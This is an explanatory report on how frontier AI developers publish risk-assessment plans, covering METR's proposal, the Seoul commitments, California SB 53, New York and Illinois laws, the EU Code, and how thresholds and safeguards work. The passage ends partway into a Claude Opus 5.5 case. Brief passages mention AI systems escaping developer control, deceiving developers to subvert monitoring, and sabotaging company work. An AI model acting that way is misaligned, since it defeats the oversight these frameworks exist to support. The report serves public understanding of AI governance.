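# How AI Developers Disclose Their Plans for Assessing Model Risk

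## What is a published risk assessment plan, and where did the practice come from?

In a published risk assessment plan, an AI developer states, before testing a model, which severe harms it will test for, which results it would consider dangerous, and how it would respond. The harms include help with biological or chemical weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developer's control. The plan is usually part of a longer document, generally called a safety framework, on how the company manages these risks. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, and since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish and follow one.

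Developers also publish two other kinds of statement about risk, which readers easily confuse with the plan. A result is what the company found when it tested a particular model. A compliance statement is the company's claim that it followed its plan. A company can publish extensive results without committing to act on them, and it can truthfully say it followed its plan even if the plan promised very little.

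An invented example shows why the order matters. A company is about to test a new model for dangerous knowledge of virology. In March it publishes a plan: it will put 100 laboratory questions to the model, with web search switched on, and if the model answers more than 60 correctly, the company will hold back the release until outside experts have tried and failed to get past its safeguards. In May the model answers 66. The company can now bring in the experts, or it can amend the plan in public, with the old figure still there for anyone to see. (It can also break the plan, but then it has broken a promise that outsiders can read.)

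If the company had published nothing in March, it would have had more choice about what to report. It could have reported that the model scored below the 70 that trained virologists score, repeated the test without web search and reported the resulting 57, or left the test out and described three others. It could have done any of these without writing anything false, and no outside reader could have told that the company chose the comparison after seeing the score.

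But the protection depends on how detailed the plan is. If the company had promised in March to "assess biological risk with appropriate tests", all those options would still have been open in May.

### Terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced existing models. Companies adopted roughly this definition at an international summit in Seoul in 2024, while California's law defines frontier models by the amount of computation used in training.

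A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. Most thresholds are descriptions in words. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, is a model that gives meaningful help to novices in creating known threats. (METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and much of this history runs through it.)

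A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk. Developers watch for misuse, restrict who gets access, protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and train models to refuse certain requests. Protecting the weights is particularly important because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's monitoring or access limits.

Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out the most a model can do. A model that fails a task at first may manage it with better instructions, software tools or extra training, and someone determined to misuse the model will try all of these. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence of low ability. Seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 included a commitment to elicit a model's full capabilities.

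Developers mostly report results in a system card, which some companies call a model card. It is published with a model and describes the model's test results and safeguards. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. If a company plans to test only before public release, its staff may already be using a model whose dangers nobody has measured.

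### METR's proposal

The idea took its present form in September 2023, when METR was still ARC Evals, a project inside another nonprofit. It became independent under its current name that December. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) starts by comparing the dangerous abilities of a developer's models with the strength of its protective measures. Under an RSP, the developer determines which abilities its current protections can handle and tests regularly for early signs that its models are exceeding them. If the models do exceed them and the developer cannot improve its protections quickly, it pauses.

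METR wanted five components in every such policy:

- limits: which observations would show that further scaling is, or might be, unsafe
- protections: which current measures are necessary to contain the risk
- evaluation: how the developer will catch warning signs promptly
- response: whether it is prepared to pause, and to handle a dangerous model with enough caution
- accountability: how outsiders can verify that the developer keeps its commitments, and how it avoids changing them in a rushed or opaque way

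The proposal gives the example of a model that could guide a would-be terrorist through biology protocols. Its developer would need to ensure that no user could get the model to help with a weapon and that nobody could steal the weights. If the developer could not prevent misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as it could and build no further models with that ability until its security was adequate. For some abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, METR thought adequate protection might be so far off that a developer could commit to an indefinite pause.

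METR expected this to appeal to people who disagreed about the danger. People who wanted a moratorium on AI development would get a halt if the dangerous abilities appeared, while people who thought the worry premature would see development continue as long as those abilities were absent. METR acknowledged that the approach works only if the evaluations are accurate enough, and that the science of such evaluations was very new. Tests could miss a real danger, or raise so many false alarms that everyone ignored them.

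The policy could also leave the world worse off if careful developers slowed down and careless ones did not. METR addressed this with an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it judged the risk from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted the alternatives, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly grading of AI companies by a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some of them by making the pledge depend on what competitors do.

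METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them to replace regulation. It hoped that companies would gain practice in testing and responding to the results, and that standards bodies and legislators could later use that experience.

### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in the same month as METR's proposal. Neither document clearly came from the other, and both probably came out of the same conversations. METR describes itself as the originator of the concept, but its proposal already links to an Anthropic post on responsible scaling, and METR had been consulting several parties before writing it.

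METR hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published a "beta" of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, according to the copy of METR's policy list in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*. Companies have kept revising these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. To check whether a company kept to its plan, a reader therefore needs to know which version was in force when the company tested the model.

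On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists firms from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, China and the United Arab Emirates. Of the sixteen, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already released detailed policies, as METR noted that August in the first edition of its comparison.

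Each signatory promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, of which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) holds an unofficial copy, is fairly specific about the contents. The companies undertook to:

- assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training
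- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how they chose them, and give examples
- describe how they would find and apply safeguards to keep risk within those thresholds
- set out what they would do if a model reached a threshold, up to not developing or deploying it at all

These are all elements of a plan. The companies promised much less about results and compliance. They agreed to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of their commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in checking whether a company follows its framework. Only the framework had a deadline. A company could nearly satisfy the letter of the Seoul text by publishing a plan and some general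 remarks about carrying it out.

The commitments were voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". In the government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the agreement but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it.

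Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the number of companies to twenty. The Paris summit, which was the deadline for publishing, opened three days later. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Microsoft on 8 February. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by March, and it still counted twelve in December. This timing suggests that a public promise with a deadline got several companies to publish, and that the rest faced little pressure once the deadline had passed. It is evidence only about publishing, because a company can write a framework without changing how it tests.

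METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents, accounts for all twenty signatories as of late 2025.

| What the signatory had published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
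| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Counting all twelve companies as having kept their promises is generous. The Seoul text called for thresholds, but METR found capability thresholds in only nine of the twelve frameworks. It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight.

Inflection AI was among the companies that published nothing. The British government's May 2024 announcement includes a statement from Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework at the summit in France, but METR's list has no framework from Inflection.

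Newer evidence is available for two of the six developers. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that Zhipu, now Z.ai, still had no published framework, and its first recommendation to Mistral is to publish a full one. The institute's index does not cover 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax or the Technology Innovation Institute, so METR's list remains the latest evidence for them. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, two large Chinese developers that never signed at Seoul, had no published framework either.

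Mistral came last of the nine companies in that index and objected to the ranking. It told the news agency AFP, in a story published by Boursorama as *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*, that the index favours closed models and penalises open-weight ones, which customers download and adapt, adding the safety controls their own setting requires. Mistral also said that it complies with the European Union's AI Act. The first point has some merit as a complaint about grading, since a developer cannot monitor a model that runs on someone else's computers. But it does not explain why Mistral had no published framework, because Meta had also released open models and did publish one. Complying with European law also does not fulfil the promise made at Seoul to publish a framework.

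Most of the leading Western developers now have a public plan of some kind, and one American state requires the largest developers to publish one. The remaining questions are what developers disclose in their plans and the reports that follow, how those disclosures compare across companies, and whether making them changes what a company does with a dangerous model.

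## What must developers publish by law, and what do only regulators see?

The companies that signed at Seoul faced no penalty for breaking their promises, but the largest developers have faced one in California since January 2026 under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that repeat most of it, often word for word.

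California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that major developers had already made publishing frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently. They made publishing a framework a legal duty and let the companies decide most of its content.

### Whom SB 53 covers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's unofficial copy of the statute, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. A well-funded company with little revenue that trains a very large model would have to publish only a short factual notice on release, without explaining how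 it assesses the model's risks.

The act covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; escaping the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A thousand small frauds that together cost more than $1 billion fall outside the definition, because no single incident is large enough.

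### The framework

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The document has to describe how the company approaches ten matters:

- building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework
- defining and assessing capability thresholds
- applying safeguards in light of those assessments
- reviewing assessments and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses one extensively inside the company
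- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new public report
- protecting unreleased model weights
- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
- assessing and managing the risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

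The act defines the harm but lets each company set its own capability threshold; the relevant clause refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". In the virology example, the company could set its limit at 60 correct answers out of 100, or at 90, or describe it in words. The act also does not forbid releasing a model that crosses the limit. Releasing it breaks state law if the company committed in its framework to hold such a model back, but a company that committed only to have senior staff consider the matter can release the model once they have done so.

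The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". After a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the change or the justification, and the act does not require the company to keep the old version online.

The 30 days also weaken the protection that comes from setting a plan before seeing the result. On a literal reading, the virology company could see its score of 66 in May, raise its limit from 60 to 70, release the model, and publish the new limit in June. Outsiders who had kept a copy of the old plan could still expose the change, but only after the release.

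### The report that comes with a model

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report must give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

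The act requires only summaries of the tests and sets no minimum length or level of detail. A company could report that it assessed biological risk and found the risk below its threshold, without giving the score or saying how hard the testers tried to elicit the ability.

A company may also redact what it publishes when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and explain why, as far as those concerns permit, and it must keep the unredacted text for five years. SB 53 has no procedure for a state official to check whether a redaction was necessary.

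The ban on false statements matters more when a report is this brief. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. A large developer that falsely claims to have followed its framework breaks the law twice, because departing from the framework is also a violation.

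### What only the state sees

The act requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't have to publish a report on it, even if it uses the model for months or to build its successor. The public can read how the company says it handles the risks of internal use in general, but not what it found when it assessed that model.

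Those findings go to the California Office of Emergency Services, which handles disaster response. A large developer must send it a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company gives the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Because the duty covers "any assessment", how much the office receives depends on how often the company's framework requires one.

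Incident reports are confidential too. A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. The only kind of incident that requires no actual harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A company therefore has no duty under this section to report the theft of a leading model's weights until somebody is hurt.

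From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about these incidents. Readers may learn how many incidents there were without learning which companies had them.

The state can also learn about problems from the companies' own staff. Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents may report a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. Since SB 53 itself creates no power to inspect a company, the state may be most likely to learn from such an employee that a company has quietly ignored its framework.

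Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on severity. A large developer can be penalized if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or does not follow its own framework. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents.

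For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear how much a company could owe in total for skipping a promised test on ten models. The state can also use older laws. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which the California Attorney General's Office filed against OpenAI in November 2026, cites unfair-competition and nuisance statutes in its caption.

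### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its law in June 2025, before California did, and then rewrote it to resemble California's. The governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, to $1 million for a first violation (previously $10 million) and $3 million for each later one (previously $30 million). The final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

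The New York State Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires frameworks to cover the same items as California's law, but a company must describe "in detail" how it handles each one. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, starting when they determine that one has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe it has. They send the report to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

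This office has more authority than its Californian counterpart. A company that wants to report on internal use less often than every three months needs the office's agreement. The office can also write rules, and may consider requiring further reports or publications if they would help safety and transparency. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office. A company that operates a frontier model in New York without filing can be fined $1,000 a day.

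Illinois has gone furthest in requiring checks on developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when large developers must begin filing ownership statements. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later. The deadline for reporting incidents is again 72 hours.

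Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires every large developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all the material the audit reasonably requires, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, but the developer may insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies.

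The auditor's report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviation, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

Lawyers who follow these statutes see the audit as the main novelty. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from transparency to verification. Before the Illinois act was signed, Akerman, another law firm, noted that California and New York had no clear mechanism yet for verifying that a developer complies with its own framework. That is a fair description of the two statutes. But even in Illinois, the auditor checks only compliance with the act, and so with the company's framework. The act does not require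 the auditor to judge whether the company chose sensible thresholds.

### The European Code of Practice

In the European Union, more of the detail goes only to the regulator. The AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

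A signatory writes a safety and security framework and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access within five business days of confirming it. By the time it puts a model on the European market, it also gives the office a model report describing the risks it assessed, the tests it ran, the safeguards it applied and its reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. It only has to publish summaries of the two documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its safeguards.

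The Code also lets companies set their own thresholds, but they must define measurable risk tiers and commit to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. SB 53 has neither requirement. The AI Act as adopted allows the Commission to impose fines from August 2026 of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The table sets out the main documents under each regime.

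| Document | Author | Deadline | Reader | Maximum sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: framework | Large frontier developer | In force since January 2026; material changes within 30 days | Public | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Frontier developer; large ones add risk summaries | At or before deployment | Public | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
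| California: internal-use summary | Large frontier developer | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Regulator | $1 million per violation |
| California: incident report | Frontier developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Regulator or other authority | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York: framework | Large frontier developer | From 1 January 2027; material changes within 30 days | Public | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
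| New York: incident report | Frontier developer | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Regulator or other authority | As above, large developers only |
| Illinois: framework | Large frontier developer | From 1 January 2028; material changes within 30 days | Public | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Illinois: audit report | Independent auditor | Yearly from 2028; out within 30 days of receipt | Public and regulator, both redacted | As above, on the developer |
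| EU Code: framework | Signatory company | Five business days after the company confirms it | Regulator; public summary where necessary | 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
| EU Code: model report | Signatory company | By market release, with up to 15 business days' grace | Regulator; public summary where necessary | As above |

### Washington

Federal law requires none of these documents. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that its terms cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. A company could meet these terms without publishing a framework, test results or its auditor's findings.

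The federal government has put more effort into removing state rules, so far without a statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December the president ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband funds. The White House released a legislative framework in March 2026. That July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which federal regulation would implicitly override some state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

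None of this has repealed SB 53 or the laws modelled on it, but political pressure may have helped stop a Utah bill that would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which passed a House committee without dissent but died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

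The federal bill most relevant to disclosure is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. As introduced, it would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the core of the three state laws. It would also let the federal government issue orders restricting a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Trahan's office. None of the three state laws contains such a power.

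Trahan has since changed her position on state laws, and her outline of 19 November would override only those weaker than the federal law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which improves the prospects for a version that spares stricter state laws. By the end of November, Trahan had not released the full text, and it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was stricter.

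The industry objects to having several rulebooks at once. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued for one harmonised national standard at a panel reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). For the documents in the table, the American part of this objection is weaker than it sounds, because the three states use the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer and the same ten-item list. Each also accepts a system card as the transparency report, so a company can write one framework for all three. The main differences are in incident deadlines, filings and the Illinois audit.

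### Letting companies write their own rules

Legislators had good reasons not to write the thresholds themselves. The tests change quickly, and a score that indicates danger on one set of questions may mean little on the next. The people who know most about testing a given model usually work for the company that built it. SB 53 contains one technical number, the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model, but legislators doubted it would last and told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definition every year. A fixed limit on virology scores would probably have become outdated sooner. SB 53 also follows the order METR had hoped for, with voluntary practice first and law afterwards.

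A company that can be punished for breaking its own rules has a reason to write vague ones. Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that correctly answers more than 60 of the 100 virology questions, and another promises only to "assess biological risk with appropriate tests". If both release models that score 66, only the first has broken the law, and it risks a fine of up to $1 million. Its lawyer might well recommend the second company's wording, which it could adopt by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

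The statutes do only a little to prevent vague frameworks. A framework that ignored thresholds, as a few of the voluntary ones did, would be hard to reconcile with the ten-item list. New York's demand for detail should help if the attorney general or the new office is willing to say when a framework has too little. Audits may even encourage vagueness, because an auditor can record a deviation from each precise promise, while a promise of "appropriate tests" will nearly always pass. The EU addresses vagueness more directly by requiring measurable tiers, but it keeps most of the evidence from the public.

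How strongly the incentive to be vague affects companies is uncertain. A $1 million fine is too small to make a company with billions in revenue comply or write more vaguely. Legal fees and bad publicity from a state lawsuit would hurt the company far more, and a company that wanted to avoid a lawsuit would have good reason to promise less.

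## How does a published plan turn test results into a release decision?

The route from a feared harm to a release decision has about nine steps, and a company that wants to promise less can do so at almost any of them. At each step, the company can decide some things before testing a model but has to judge others after seeing the results. The order resembles risk management in older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the stages that general standards share. An organisation first sets criteria for how much risk it will accept, like the figure of 60 in the virology example. It then identifies the risks, analyses their likelihood and severity, compares them with the criteria, and reduces them until they are acceptable. The paper also finds that AI developers' emerging practices often fit these standards poorly.

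### From a feared harm to a threshold

A developer starts by naming a risk and describing a threat model, which is a path by which an AI model could cause that harm. For biological weapons, the path might begin with a person who has some scientific training and wants to make a known agent, but lacks practical knowledge that the model could supply. Testers use the path to decide which abilities to look for and what kind of user the model would be helping. According to framework text quoted by METR, Google DeepMind works backwards from such paths to the smallest set of abilities a model would need, and uses those as its thresholds. A company can publish its list of paths in advance, but it still has to judge which ones are plausible enough to test, and the list will leave out any path that nobody at the company has thought of.

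The company then sets the capability threshold. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "meaningful" help to novices, which is hard to judge without a comparison, so OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the previous year's, each might add too little help to cross the threshold, even if the combined gains from five models made a novice dangerous. But someone at OpenAI still has to decide how much help is meaningful.

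A company can also write something ambiguous without noticing. In February 2026, Anthropic described one threshold as AI compressing two years of AI progress into one. Because the text was public, readers were able to raise a problem with it. Anthropic (2026) reports that they asked for clearer language because the phrase could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or researchers' productivity. Researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast, so the two meanings set different thresholds. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April.

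### Tests that stand in for the harm

Nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone carry out an attack, so developers use substitutes. They ask the model questions, have specialists try to get dangerous help from it and judge the quality of that help, or run uplift trials, which compare how well people do a harmless but related task with and without the model. A company can name its tests in advance, but it still has to judge how well they represent the real danger. For instance, the 100 virology questions test whether a model gives correct answers about laboratory procedure, but a person who has read those answers may still fail in the laboratory.

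The plan should also specify when the company will test. Testing during training can reveal a dangerous ability before the company has a finished model that others would want to steal. Testing before internal use protects against harm from the company's own staff or from the model itself, and testing before release gives the company its last chance to keep the model from the public. Testing still matters after release because new software tools can make an unchanged model more capable. A company can test at set intervals, but it usually still has to judge whether an update is large enough to need new tests.

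Models also improve between tests, so testers need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy included one, which it called a "6x scaling buffer". In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead, because it could not predict the margin with confidence using its existing techniques.

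For elicitation, a plan can specify the tools, the number of attempts, and the use of a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has no safeguards and so will not refuse the testers' requests. Deciding when testers have tried hard enough is harder, because failing to find a better method does not prove that none exists. Anthropic admitted in the same 2024 disclosure that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low.

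The developer then compares the test result with a cut-off. If the limit is 60, a model that scores 66 has clearly exceeded it. Microsoft's framework defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. A 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed release under the company's ordinary safeguards if a model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, which left staff to decide how far was sufficient. A numerical limit removes that discretion but may be set in the wrong place. The virology company's limit of 60 is a guess about where danger begins, and a model that scores 58 could also be dangerous.

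### When tests cannot rule an ability out

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability with one convincing result, such as an uplift trial in which novices with the model succeed at work that novices without it cannot do. To rule the ability out, testers need a task that any model with the ability could do, and the model must fail it despite thorough elicitation.

Suppose a model must know basic laboratory procedure before it can guide a novice to a biological weapon. If it fails virology questions that test this knowledge, the company can conclude that it lacks the dangerous ability. Passing shows only that the model knows the procedures, which is probably not enough to guide a novice. As models improve, they pass more of these preliminary tests, and the company can neither show that they have the dangerous ability nor rule it out.

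When test results are unclear, the cautious response is a precautionary classification, which means treating the model as though it had crossed the threshold and applying the corresponding safeguards. The safeguards may turn out to be unnecessary, costing money and inconveniencing legitimate users, but omitting them when they are needed could contribute to mass deaths. Counting unclear results as safe would also let a company avoid expensive safeguards by running weak tests.

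According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with its third tier of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model gave the level of help with weapons that called for them. An ASL-3 label therefore does not mean that Anthropic had shown a model could give that help.

The approach becomes harder to sustain at higher thresholds, where the safeguards are more expensive or may not exist yet. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Rather than classify the model as having crossed, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for models clearly more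 capable than Opus 4.5.

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote its policy. *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on a later Anthropic system card, describes the new version as putting less weight on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on assessing overall risk. This is a sensible change when tests can no longer show whether a model has crossed a threshold, but it makes the release decision depend more on the company's opinion of its own model.

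### Safeguards, remaining risk and the final decision

A company can promise particular safeguards for each threshold. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its planned ASL-3 protections: controls on access, filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring for misuse, and a procedure for responding when someone finds a way past the filters. A company could also commit to a test that its safeguards must pass before release.

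It is harder to decide how strict the filters should be, because a filter that catches more misuse generally also blocks more legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026, after the model's release, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. The system card from the release may therefore be out of date.

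After applying safeguards, a company has to judge the remaining risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, covers a single model released to the general public as Claude Fable 5.1 and, with looser safeguards, to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The card's summary attaches no probability to either label, so readers can't tell from it how much the estimate rose. A plan could at least state in advance which label would prevent a release.

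A plan can name who makes the final release decision and who may overrule it, and require a written record of the reasons before release. OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group that reviews and approves its threat models. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. A right to request a review is weaker than a right to stop a release, since management could receive a critical review and release the model anyway. Even a veto is effective only if the person who holds it gets the evidence in time and is willing to block the release.

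### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 shows how much of this process a reader can follow. Under its policy, Anthropic commits to test its models regularly against catastrophic-risk thresholds and publish the results. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

CB-1 concerns known weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a page of outside notes on the policy, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage, and to use it.

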